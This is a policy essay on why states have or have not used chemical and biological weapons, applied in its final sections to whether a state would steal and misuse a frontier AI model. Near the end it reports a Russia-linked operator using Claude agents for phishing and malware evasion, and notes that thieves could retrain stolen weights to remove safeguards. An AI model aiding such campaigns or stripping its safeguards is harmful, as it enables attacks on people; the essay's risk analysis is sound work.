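Deaths are only one measure of an attack's success. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella to keep voters away from a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed no one, and investigators took about a year to establish that the outbreak was deliberate. Small non-state attacks can therefore escape notice too, though failed attempts at mass murder are often discovered when police arrest a group's members.

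Only a small share of non-state groups' attempts killed anyone. Aum's biological attempts all failed, and few of the Islamic State's attacks were lethal. But many state attacks also killed few people. Syria's chlorine attacks caused fewer than one recorded death each on average. Lethality depended heavily on the agent and on how many people were trapped in the gas.

### Why states account for most of the deaths

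Aum's two sarin attacks and the anthrax letters killed 27 people. The lowest serious estimate of deaths in the Ghouta attack is 281, about ten times as many. In *Time To Fund the OPCW*, Erath (2026) writes that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993 and that governments, above all Syria's, were responsible for most of those deaths. The gap between state and non-state killings is much wider if Iraq's attacks in the 1980s and Japan's in the 1940s are included.

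This is compatible with most capable governments never having attacked, because a few states did nearly all the killing. Their factories, aircraft and armies let them attack repeatedly. The police broke up Aum's leadership within months of the subway attack, whereas Iraq used gas for five years. The danger depends on which government has the weapon and whether it is fighting a war, so an average across all states hides most of it.

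A higher attack rate among states doesn't show that they are more willing than terrorists to kill this way. The attack rate is the share of actors able to attack multiplied by the share of those able actors that choose to. Suppose that only two of 100 violent groups can make an effective chemical weapon, and both use it, while 18 governments all have such weapons and three use them on a large scale. The groups' attack rate is 2 percent and the governments' is 17 percent, even though every capable group attacked and most capable governments held back.

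Aum and the Islamic State both used the chemical weapons they made, while most governments that had chemical weapons kept them in storage. But outsiders often learn that a group had a working weapon only because it attacked, whereas treaty declarations have revealed many governments that had weapons and never used them. A group that made a weapon and then decided not to use it could easily leave no trace. Al-Qaeda worked on anthrax in Afghanistan before 2001 and never attacked with it, but it apparently had no usable weapon, so this is weak evidence of what it would have done with one.

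Chlorine allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because it is a common industrial chemical and takes much less skill to obtain than sarin. Many governments and armed groups have had access to it during wars since 1945, but only a small minority are known to have used it as a weapon. The Syrian government and the Islamic State both used it in the Syrian civil war.

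## What explains restraint: deterrence, taboo, treaties or low military value?

Most governments that had chemical or biological weapons never used them on a large scale, but they may have held back for different reasons. Scholars have pointed to fear of retaliation, moral taboo, treaties, the preferences of armed forces, how secure a ruler feels at home, and the weapons' limited military value. These explanations often predict the same behavior, so the most useful cases are those in which their predictions differ.

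### What each explanation predicts

If fear of retaliation explains restraint, governments should be more willing to use chemical and biological weapons against enemies who can't retaliate. In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Price and Tannenwald accept that this fear sometimes matters but doubt that it is enough to explain restraint. They list wars, including France's war in Algeria, the Korean War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, in which governments did not use lethal gas even though the enemy could not have replied in kind. They also ask why governments would fear retaliation with gas more than other kinds, since in the Second World War they firebombed cities and sank merchant ships even though they could expect retaliation for both.

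Richard Price attributes restraint to a taboo, which he traces to politics and luck. The Hague Conference of 1899 banned asphyxiating shells before anyone had developed one, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, British and American chemical companies seeking tariffs and gas warfare departments protecting their budgets exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks, which unintentionally strengthened the demand for a ban. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete prohibition. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its gas clause became the basis for the Geneva Protocol.

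If Price is right, we would expect governments to sometimes refuse to use gas even when it would be safe and effective, and to hide or make excuses for any use of it. He and Tannenwald also expect the taboo to protect some people less than others. The Hague ban applied only to wars among its signatories, and Italy defended its conduct in Ethiopia in 1935–36 by saying the Ethiopians were not a civilized nation.

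Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations, makes a similar case about biological weapons in Paxton's essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024). She argues that people find disease uniquely disgusting, reject anyone who would spread it deliberately, and treat biological warfare as an exceptional threat. She also argues that uselessness can't explain why governments don't use biological weapons, because analysts disagree about whether they are useful. This doesn't follow, because a government may decide not to use a weapon that its own generals think is useless, even if analysts elsewhere disagree.

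If treaties work by themselves, members should use these weapons less than non-members do. The Geneva Protocol's record is poor. Italy, Egypt, Iraq and Syria had all joined before they used gas, while the United States fought the Second World War and the Korean War without lethal gas and did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Treaties may still help indirectly, by putting the taboo in writing or by letting inspectors in.

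*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) explains restraint by each armed service's beliefs about how to win wars. Officers neglect weapons that don't fit those beliefs. They play down an incident in which the enemy seems to have used such a weapon, but treat a similar incident as a reason to escalate when the weapon suits their plans.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar, thinks most writing on chemical and biological weapons pays too much attention to foreign enemies. Under his theory of regime security, summarized in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013), authoritarian governments also acquire and use these weapons because of coups, insurgencies and domestic rivals. His main cases are South Africa and Iraq. If he is right, the threat of retaliation by other states may do little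 to stop a government that intends to use the weapons on its own citizens.

Cross and Carus favor the simplest explanation for restraint with biological weapons, which is that they are not much use in war. They think governments readily ban weapons they consider useless or marginal, especially if they gain diplomatic standing from it, and that the taboo is mostly a result of this. They think biological weapons are more useful for covert killing and sabotage, so they expect them to be used for those purposes rather than on battlefields.

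### Gas in the Second World War

Britain and Germany promised each other in 1939 not to use gas first, but both prepared to use it. Both saw some military value in it, and a British review that year predicted that chemical troops would do more in the next war than they had in the last. Yet neither army used gas against the other in almost six years of fighting.

Allied leaders explicitly threatened retaliation. In February 1943, after hearing that Germany might use gas against Soviet troops, Winston Churchill wrote to his military chiefs that Britain would answer by "drenching the German cities with gas," according to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*. That June, President Franklin Roosevelt combined a threat with a moral claim, saying that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons, according to War History Online's *Why Wasn't Poison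 Gas Used In WWII?*

Germany had nerve agents and the Allies did not, but German experts wrongly believed the Allies had them too. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, says fear of retaliation significantly influenced the German armed forces. He also gives more practical reasons: many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, Germany was winning without them, and raw materials later ran short.

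Fear of retaliation explains why neither side wanted to start a gas war. It does less to explain what happened when one seemed to have started already:

- In 1939 Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge and killed several German soldiers. German commanders assumed, correctly but on little evidence, that the Polish high command had not ordered it.
- In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard wounds. Their superiors conceded that one gas bomb might have fallen and otherwise ignored the matter.
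- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari, Italy, that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The gas contaminated the harbor and drifted over the town, and many people died. The Allies censored reports instead of using the disaster against Germany.
- During the fighting at Anzio, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions and gas drifted toward the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

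Someone who thinks deterrence was decisive can reply that governments behave this way when they are terrified of a gas war. Legro answers by comparing gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Diplomats had also condemned both between the wars, and governments wanted to limit them in 1939, but those limits soon collapsed, partly because of accidents. When German aircraft bombed London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin.

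Legro attributes the difference to the armed services. The Royal Air Force had organized itself around strategic bombing and did not want gas to take aircraft space from explosives and incendiaries. British army officers disliked gas and looked down on technical specialists. The German army relied on speed, and gas slowed troops and clogged supply lines. Legro's theory correctly predicts all seven outcomes he examines, and the three rival theories he tests do much worse. But he chose the cases and judged each service's culture himself. The cases also all concern accidental escalation, so they are weaker evidence about deliberate decisions to attack.

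The best evidence of Churchill's view on deliberate attacks is a July 1944 memo to General Ismay. He wrote that it might be several weeks before he asked the military to "drench Germany with poison gas," and that if they did it, they should do it "one hundred per cent." Historians disagree about whether he would have used gas first. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* portrays him as willing to and his military chiefs as appalled, while the article on Nazi sarin says he would only have retaliated. The memo fits The Herald's account better, since Germany had not used gas on British forces. The chiefs, led by the air force, argued against using gas because they preferred weapons they already knew worked. That preference, rather than a taboo, helped hold Churchill back.

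In the Pacific, by contrast, the American generals George Marshall and Douglas MacArthur wanted to use gas by 1945, according to Bernstein in *Poison Gas*. Price and Tannenwald think gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, and that Japan could not have retaliated. The second claim is too strong, because Japan had gas and was using it in China, and in 1942 British commanders feared gas attacks on India. By 1945, though, Japan could do little to the United States. Roosevelt's public commitment against first use probably mattered, and it is some of the best evidence for the taboo. But he died in April, and the war ended in August before anyone had to make a final decision. By then the United States had accepted the deliberate bombing of civilians, as American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985) points out, so it is hard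 to be confident that the taboo on gas would have survived an invasion of Japan.

Throughout the years when Germany kept gas off the battlefield, it murdered Jews and others who could not retaliate in gas chambers. In September 1944 a Jewish group, the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten Germany with gas attacks unless the murders stopped (Moon, in *Pressing at the Limits*). The Allies never made that threat. The German government had no moral objection to killing with gas, so the taboo can't explain its restraint toward British and American troops, but fear of retaliation and the army's own plans can.

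### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defense. Most of the explanations fit this decision poorly. No enemy had threatened to punish the United States for having the weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention did not yet exist. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability. The program had nothing to do with internal enemies.

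Low military value explains restraint much better. Cross and Carus write that the United States, Britain and France gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence instead. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar, notes in Paxton's collection that the American program lasted 27 years and cost an estimated $700 million, but produced only a small arsenal of bombs and no missile to deliver the agents. Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences."

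American biological weapons had some military value, since the program could spread agents on a large scale. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads did not need them, but they might have been more valuable to a country without a nuclear arsenal. Matthew Meselson, who later led the Sverdlovsk investigation, was among the scientists urging Washington to give up biological weapons. He worried that American research was showing poorer countries how to acquire a cheap weapon of mass killing.

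Public revulsion also played a part. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam drew criticism, and in March 1968 thousands of sheep died near a US Army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial. But these controversies were about chemicals, and Nixon kept the chemical arsenal, promising only not to use lethal gas first. If revulsion had been decisive, he would more likely have given up chemical weapons too. Revulsion helps explain why he reviewed the weapons in 1969, but low military value better explains why he gave up only the biological ones.

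The Soviet Union is a problem for the low-value explanation, because its leadership expanded a program that many of its own generals thought unnecessary. Low military value makes weapons easy for a government to give up, but it may not be enough to end a program that ambitious scientists want to continue. Cross and Carus write that influential scientists played a decisive role in launching several countries' programs, often with only vague ideas about military use. They also cite the historian Erhard Geissler's finding that the Nazi SS worked on offensive biological weapons although Hitler had explicitly forbidden it.

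### Comparing the cases

The table compares these two cases with the main users of chemical and biological weapons since the 1930s and with the Soviet program.

| State | Target | Could the target retaliate severely? | Hidden or denied? | What the weapon offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | Ethiopians | No | At first, then excused | An easy weapon against people without masks |
| Japan, 1937–45 | Chinese troops and civilians | No | Yes | An advantage over poorly protected troops; little clear gain from germs |
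| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Each other (not used) | Yes | – | Surprise at first, then a slower war |
| United States, 1945 | Japanese troops (not used) | Barely | – | A way to reach soldiers in caves |
| Egypt, 1960s | Yemeni villagers | No | Yes | Terror in remote areas |
| United States, until 1969 | None (program ended) | Yes, if the Soviet Union | Program acknowledged | Little that nuclear weapons lacked |
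| Soviet Union, 1971–91 | None (never used) | Yes, if NATO or China | Yes | Unclear even to its planners |
| Iraq, 1983–88 | Iranians and Kurds | Very little | Until 1988 | A way to stop mass attacks and empty villages |
| Iraq, early 1991 | Coalition and Israel (not used) | Yes | – | A last resort |
| Iraq, March 1991 | Shia rebels | No | Yes | Hope of crushing the revolt quickly |
| Syria, 2012–19 | Rebel-held towns | No, though foreign powers could | Yes | Terror, and gas that reached people in basements |
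| Russia and North Korea, since 2017 | Individual opponents | No | Yes | Deniability, or a public warning |

None of these governments used the weapons on a large scale against an enemy that could retaliate severely. This pattern is good evidence for deterrence, but the First World War is a large exception. The major armies gassed one another for more than three years, knowing that their enemies would retaliate. The threat of retaliation may have worked better in the Second World War partly because people remembered that gas had failed to break the stalemate in the First.

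Weak victims usually lacked masks, shelters and trained medical teams, so gas worked better on them. The pattern in the table therefore fits low military value almost as well as it fits deterrence. The American decision in the Pacific is a rare test of both explanations, because gas looked useful and Japan could barely retaliate. The United States still held back, which neither explanation predicts.

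States did not usually gas opponents who were too weak to retaliate, either. France, the United States and the Soviet Union all fought long wars against guerrillas who could not reply in kind, and none is reliably known to have used lethal gas in them on a large scale. Regime security may explain part of the difference. Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad were fighting for survival at home for much of the time, while a French or American president could survive losing a colonial or foreign war. But regime security doesn't explain why Italy, Japan and Egypt used gas, since all three were fighting abroad.

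### Does hiding the weapon show that the taboo works?

Nearly every user in the table lied about using these weapons. Price (2013) argues in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the Ghouta attack paradoxically reinforced the taboo, because both sides in Syria denied using gas and most governments responded with outrage. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he makes the same point about earlier users, arguing that they helped mark gas as aberrant by refusing to admit they had used it.

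Critics can fairly ask what evidence would count against this theory if both obeying the norm and secretly breaking it count in its favor. A state that lies about using chemical weapons may only be trying to avoid punishment. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* questions whether the norm survived Syria, since no strikes followed the Ghouta attack and prosecutions seemed unlikely.

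An open defense of gas as a humane or ordinary weapon would be evidence against Price's taboo explanation. Governments once made that defense but have largely stopped. When Germany first used chlorine in 1915, it argued that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. In the 1920s an American senator, David Reed, opposed the Geneva Protocol on the grounds that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel, and Churchill had called it "more merciful" than high explosive. Iraq faced hardly any punishment in the 1980s, but it did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran. Even then it claimed self-defense and said it supported the general rule against using gas. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they saw the matter differently because "you are living on a civilized continent."

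The taboo changed what governments were willing to say, and it gives other countries a reason to respond. It protects victims only if one of those countries does respond. Iraq's reluctance to admit what it was doing did not protect the Kurds of Halabja.

Price's better argument for the taboo's effect on behavior is about what armies prepare for. He and Tannenwald point out that armies were poorly prepared for gas warfare in 1939 partly because of legal and moral opposition between the wars. If so, the taboo may explain some of the low military value that Cross and Carus describe, because a weapon that officers are ashamed to develop will not work well. This is plausible for democracies with public debates but much less so for the Soviet Union, where the taboo mainly encouraged secrecy.

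### Could new technology end the restraint?

The reason for restraint affects how long it is likely to last. A government that fears retaliation may still attack rebels, exiles or anyone else without a powerful protector. One that sees no use for a weapon may change its mind if it becomes more effective or easier to control. A taboo may weaken if attacks go unpunished. A military's dislike of a weapon offers little protection if the intelligence services run the program.

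Cross and Carus argue that advances in biology and AI will not by themselves start a biological arms race. Biology has advanced enormously, they write, without a matching rise in state programs. In past arms races, rivals could see and count each other's ships, bombers and missiles, but governments hide biological programs and often keep no stockpile to compare. A secret weapon can't deter anyone or bring prestige. Russia has accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories for a decade, but no country appears to have started a program in response. Cross and Carus also think the COVID-19 pandemic made contagious weapons less attractive by showing how unpredictably a disease spreads.

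The main objection to Cross and Carus follows from their own theory that governments hold back mostly because the weapons are not very useful. If that is right, making the weapons more useful should weaken restraint. Cross and Carus reply that AI's effect remains unproven and that a military program still needs money, facilities and experienced people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the Soviet Union tried to field newly engineered pathogens for the last 20 years of its program and failed. In 2024 she argued that AI models supply information but not the practical skill that laboratory work requires.

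That last point is now dated. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems that generate hypotheses, coordinate experiments and analyze the results, and laboratories that increasingly automate the physical work. They conclude that capabilities once confined to state programs are spreading and that attackers now have the advantage over defenders. But this evidence is about what governments and others could do, and we can infer little from it about what they want to do, which is Cross and Carus's subject.

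Governments' beliefs about weapons technology may affect their restraint as much as the technology itself does. In Paxton's collection, the philosopher Alex John London warns that governments may abandon nonproliferation efforts if they merely think AI is giving their rivals new weapons. In the same book, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane suggest that the damage from COVID-19 may have made biological weapons more attractive. Cross and Carus believe the opposite. Neither side has direct evidence of how any government reacted.

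Cross and Carus are probably right that an arms race is unlikely. But the Soviet Union expanded its program after its main rival had stopped competing, so a government can build these weapons without an arms race. Small covert programs are also hard to detect, so the lack of a visible increase is weak evidence that no government has changed its mind.

### Changing the incentives

Yassif, Korol and Kane argue that a capable state has too many resources for others to deny it the means of making biological weapons. They propose influencing its intentions instead, through greater transparency, better attribution and real penalties.

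Faster attribution would raise *q*, the chance that others identify and punish an attacker. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe software that recognizes the patterns a laboratory leaves in the DNA it engineers. In a 2020 competition, one system named the correct laboratory for 81.9 percent of engineered sequences. But such systems can only recognize laboratories in their training data, and public collections largely lack data from laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens. A secret military laboratory would have strong reason to keep its data out of these collections, and future AI tools might help it disguise its work. These forensic tools also need early samples and good disease monitoring. In 2025 the US government withdrew $11.4 billion in public health funding from state and local authorities, though some states have won part of it back in court.

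Better forensic evidence would have helped at Sverdlovsk, where the dispute over the facts lasted for years. It would have made much less difference in Iraq, where other governments knew who was using gas and did not want to punish it. Attribution deters only if *C*, the severity of the response, is also high, and that requires political will, which better forensics cannot create. Committing in advance to specific penalties might help, as the threat of further strikes on Syria after Douma may have done.

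Transparency measures have worked better than their critics allow. The George W. Bush administration rejected a verification protocol for the BWC in 2001, partly because peaceful and military biology look so alike that inspectors could miss a violation. Tristan Volpe, another contributor to Paxton's collection, considers biotechnology one of the hardest fields for arms control for the same reason. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that inspections can help even when they find no weapon, because a government that expects a visit may have to stop work, move it or destroy material, and can lose skills and fragile organisms in the process. Inspections, or the prospect of them, had some of this effect in the Soviet Union and Iraq. Both governments also tried to hide what they could, so inspections are better at disrupting a program than at proving that none exists.

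Sherwood-Randall and colleagues place most hope in resilience: detecting an outbreak early, treating people quickly and recovering fast, so that an attack achieves little. Resilience works even if the attacker is never identified, and it also saves lives in natural epidemics, so it is worth having even if it deters no one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that advertising defenses will discourage attackers, because the defenses are weak and constant talk of the threat makes the weapons look attractive. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote in 1999 that "the enemy drew our attention" to the weapons by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have officials stress how often weapons programs fail. That advice is sound only as long as the programs do often fail, and officials who play down the danger may find it harder to fund defenses.

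Bentley wants governments to strengthen the taboo directly. Her model is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which its supporters designed to stigmatize those weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so it is not an encouraging precedent. But stigmatizing a weapon takes few resources and makes other penalties easier to justify.

Almost all these proposals are meant to protect a country from foreign attack. Koblentz's theory suggests that many of the most likely victims live under the attacker's own rule, where the government controls the hospitals, the borders and access to samples. Better disease monitoring in the United States would not have helped people in Halabja or Ghouta. Deterring those attacks depended on whether foreign governments would threaten something the ruler valued and carry out the threat.

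## Do these cases tell us what a state would do with a stolen AI model?

These cases are only a partial guide, because a stolen model is not a weapon. A government that wanted to kill people with its help would still have to make an agent, order an attack and face the response. The history of chemical and biological weapons is good evidence about decisions like those. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone would notice the theft, or whether the thief could keep its copy from spreading.

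### How developers treat states

The American company Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the catastrophic risks posed by its Claude models. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) judged that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of the company's more capable models, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing." The report does not treat states as harmless, and mentions "credible evidence" of secret weapons programs, citing the State Department assessment that accuses Russia and North Korea of having them.

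Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded state-sponsored programs that specifically targeted the company because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. Leaving states out looks like a bet on their restraint, but this reason depended on how much the model could help them. A more capable model could prove that expectation wrong, however governments behave.

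In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons, according to the company's version history (2026). The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, no longer mention state programs. The threshold for novel weapons refers instead to a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Most state biological weapons programs had fewer than 100 staff, so the new wording still fits many of them.

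The policy recommends stronger security as models become more dangerous:

| What the model can do | Whom security should stop |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams |
| Replace the scarce experts needed for novel ones | Well-resourced groups |
| Automate or greatly speed up research in fields such as AI and weapons development | Everyone, including teams that top-tier states support |

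These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. For the last two rows, it suggests roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. That level should stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence services, but only the fifth should stop their top-priority ones. A developer could therefore meet the recommendation and still have its model weights stolen by a determined major power.

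Anthropic's next assessment, in August 2026, said its protections did not cover attacks by states. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the protections target criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop a state that attacks through previously unknown software flaws. It also expects theft to become more tempting, because stricter customer checks and defenses against copying a model's outputs make other ways of getting an unrestricted model more expensive.

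Other developers also promise to protect their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such commitments in 11 companies' policies. But such a promise means little unless the company specifies which thieves it intends to stop.

### Would a safety regime make a state safe?

Under Anthropic's current policy, security should match the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime." Members of such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. The historical record can test this condition.

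In 1975 the Soviet Union would have appeared to be complying with the ban on biological weapons. Russia and Syria later gave up their declared chemical weapons under inspection while hiding others. So even real and costly compliance with part of an agreement doesn't show that a government is complying with the rest.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it asks for a *credible* regime, which the BWC never was. But the regime it describes consists mainly of outside bodies reviewing AI developers' safety arguments, and the thief may not be a developer. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program behind a civilian pharmaceutical organization, and Russia kept its military laboratories closed to outsiders after many civilian ones had opened. A country's AI companies could similarly pass every review while its intelligence service ran a stolen model on its own computers. To be credible on this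 point, a regime would need access to military and intelligence agencies, and its inspectors would be looking for a model that fits on a few storage drives.

No existing arrangement comes close to ruling out an attack by the major powers, so by Anthropic's own wording, the strongest plausible attackers include them. An imperfect arrangement could still be worth having, since the prospect of inspectors was enough to make the Politburo discuss destroying its biological stockpiles. But it would not justify weaker security against states that joined it.

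### How a stolen model differs from an arsenal

| | Chemical or biological arsenal | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see that a state has it? | Often, in time. Factories and test sites are hard to hide, though small stocks are not. | Rarely. The weights are files, and the computers that run them have ordinary uses. |
| Can investigators trace harm to it? | Often. Samples, munitions and even wind records have identified the source. | Probably not. A weapon need carry no sign of the advice behind it. |
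| Does a treaty cover it? | Yes. | No treaty bans keeping a stolen model, though the BWC and CWC still ban the weapons. |
| Does it have other uses? | Almost none. | A great many, in research, business, spying and war. |
| How easily can its owner copy it? | Slowly, and some agents decay in storage. | Quickly, cheaply and perfectly. |

Most of these differences make a state less likely to hold back from getting and keeping a stolen model. Governments broke their promises about chemical and biological arsenals even though these needed dozens of buildings and thousands of workers. A stolen model is far easier to hide, and having one would break no arms-control promise. The taboo wouldn't discourage a state either, because running a language model carries none of the shame that officers may feel about developing poison gas.

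Theft is also a poor clue to intent because a model has so many other uses. Inspectors who find nerve agent munitions can be fairly sure what the owner intended. But an intelligence service that steals a model may want help with software, translation, drone design or something else, and the officials who ordered the theft may never have thought about biology. Other states would then find it hard to know what they were trying to deter.

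The evidence about use applies better to a stolen model. A gas attack on a city would be just as visible if the attacker had used a model to help plan it, and the victims' allies would have the same reasons to respond. In the deterrence formula, the model would mainly raise *p*, the attacker's chance of success.

It might also lower *q*, the chance of being identified and punished. Generous, Cook and Pruet, all connected with the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, list the loss of confident attribution among the ways deterrence could fail in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025). There are already signs of this problem in hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a sophisticated attack no longer reliably points to a sophisticated attacker, because lone operators with AI now run campaigns that used to need a skilled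 team. Something similar could happen with poisons. The purity of the Salisbury agent counted as evidence that a state had made it. If a model ever helped small groups make agents that pure, purity would be weaker evidence of a state producer, and a government could more plausibly blame terrorists for its own attack.

### Why theft by a state may be the lesser danger

The best argument for worrying less about states is that they already have experts. Biopreparat alone employed about 9,000 scientists and engineers. A model can't add much to such an organization, but it could add more to a small group, which may lack nearly everything.

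Anthropic's tests up to February support this. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent. Every plan still contained errors serious enough to make it fail. In a harder trial for people with PhD-level training, the plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic considered an average of 1.8 enough to rule out a serious danger. Anthropic concluded that its best model at the time could not help well-resourced groups make novel weapons.

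States also have more attractive uses for a model. In the clearest recent example, a Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude to attack more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents sent phishing emails, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it. The operator also stole the software behind a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions other cases linked to China, Iran and Yemen.

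These cases are good evidence that governments want AI for espionage and war, but poor evidence that they don't want it for biological weapons. Anthropic can only catch people who use its own services. A government planning something as incriminating as a biological weapon would have strong reason to avoid a service that monitors its users, and a private copy of the weights would let it do so.

A state can also be dangerous without stealing or misusing an American model. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, which anyone can download, Anthropic argued that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security ministry to use in drones, surveillance and repression. Anthropic treated cyberattacks and biological weapons as a secondary concern. Someone who accepts that ranking could still want strong security against state theft, for reasons largely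 unrelated to mass killing.

Finally, states have a lot to lose. Since the 1930s, no government in this history has used these weapons on a large scale against an enemy that could retaliate severely. The governments best able to steal a frontier model are mostly large powers with nuclear-armed rivals, so fear of retaliation should restrain them most.

### Why it may not be

The point about experts holds for known weapons but is much weaker for new ones. A state that can already make sarin gains little from a model that explains how. But the Soviet Union, despite all its scientists, spent 20 years trying to field newly engineered pathogens and failed. Even a well-staffed program starts with a low chance of success on a new weapon, so a model has room to improve its odds.

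Models have also improved since February. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released later in the year, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and at first blocked nearly all biology questions. The same announcement cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, and adds that access to frontier models could speed up these programs. A week later, Anthropic still rated the risk from novel weapons as low, though with substantial uncertainty, according to ai.rud.is. Even so, the claim that states gain too little to matter looks weaker than it did when Anthropic first relied on it.

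Anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the safeguards described in that announcement, because those are separate programs that screen questions and answers on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also leaves some dangerous material out of its training data, but concedes that a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this by training the model further. States are the thieves most likely to have the skill and computers to do that.

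Weaker states have money, laboratories and legal cover, but unlike great powers they have too few good scientists, which is the shortage a model could best relieve. Iraq depended on West German companies to build its main chemical plant, and most biological programs never produced an effective weapon. The governments that have used gas on a large scale since 1945 (Egypt, Iraq and Syria) were roughly of this kind. They would probably have struggled to break into a leading AI company themselves, but an ally could share a stolen model with such a state, and Syria had a powerful ally.

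A state could also lose its copy. The Soviet program was very secretive, yet a scientist stole a bacterial strain for his doctorate and two senior managers defected. A disgruntled employee could steal a model at least as easily. In its February assessment, Anthropic judged it unlikely that someone would steal its weights and make a version without safeguards widely available, partly because the thief would have to spread the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. Anthropic may be able to detect and shut down a public website, but not a government's transfer of files to an ally or a militia.

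None of the governments in this history is known to have given a terrorist group a working chemical or biological weapon, which is mildly reassuring about whether a state would pass a stolen model to a proxy. However, investigators may be able to trace a sample of nerve agent to the government that supplied it. A copied model would be much harder to trace, especially if several governments had stolen the same one.

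The last worry is that a state would use a stolen model to help with killings it could deny. Russia and North Korea evidently thought that killing individuals with nerve agents was worth the likely penalties. A model could make such killings easier to plan or the poison harder to identify, and a government with Russia's record would probably use it that way if it helped. These would be murders on a small scale, though, so security policies that aim to prevent catastrophes may reasonably give them less weight.

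### An example with invented numbers

These arguments pull in different directions, so it helps to put them into one sum. For each kind of thief, expected deaths are

*chance of theft × chance of attempt × added chance of success × deaths*.

The third term, uplift, is how much the model increases a state's chance of success. A state that would have succeeded anyway gains nothing from the theft. The numbers below are invented and are meant only for comparison.

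| | State | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stealing the model | 40% | 2% |
| Chance of then attempting a mass killing | 0.2% | 50% |
| Added chance of success | 5% | 4% |
| Deaths if it succeeds | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| **Expected deaths** | **0.4** | **2.0** |

On these numbers the small group is five times as dangerous, even though it is 20 times less likely to get the model. But the ranking is fragile:

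| Change to one input | State | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| State's chance of attempt is 5%, not 0.2% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Model doubles its added benefit to the state | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Better security cuts the group's chance of theft to 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| State's copy has a 10% chance of reaching the group | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The state's chance of attempting a mass killing matters most. The two thieves are equally dangerous when it is 1 percent, since 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 2. People could reasonably put this chance anywhere from one in a thousand to one in ten, a wider range than for most of the other inputs. History doesn't narrow the range enough to settle the comparison, because the 95 percent interval for the share of biological programs that led to large-scale use runs from 0.1 to 21 percent, and the 1 percent break-even point is well inside it. Most governments have no program at all,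 which lowers the estimate, while a ruler fighting for survival against his own people would warrant a much higher one.

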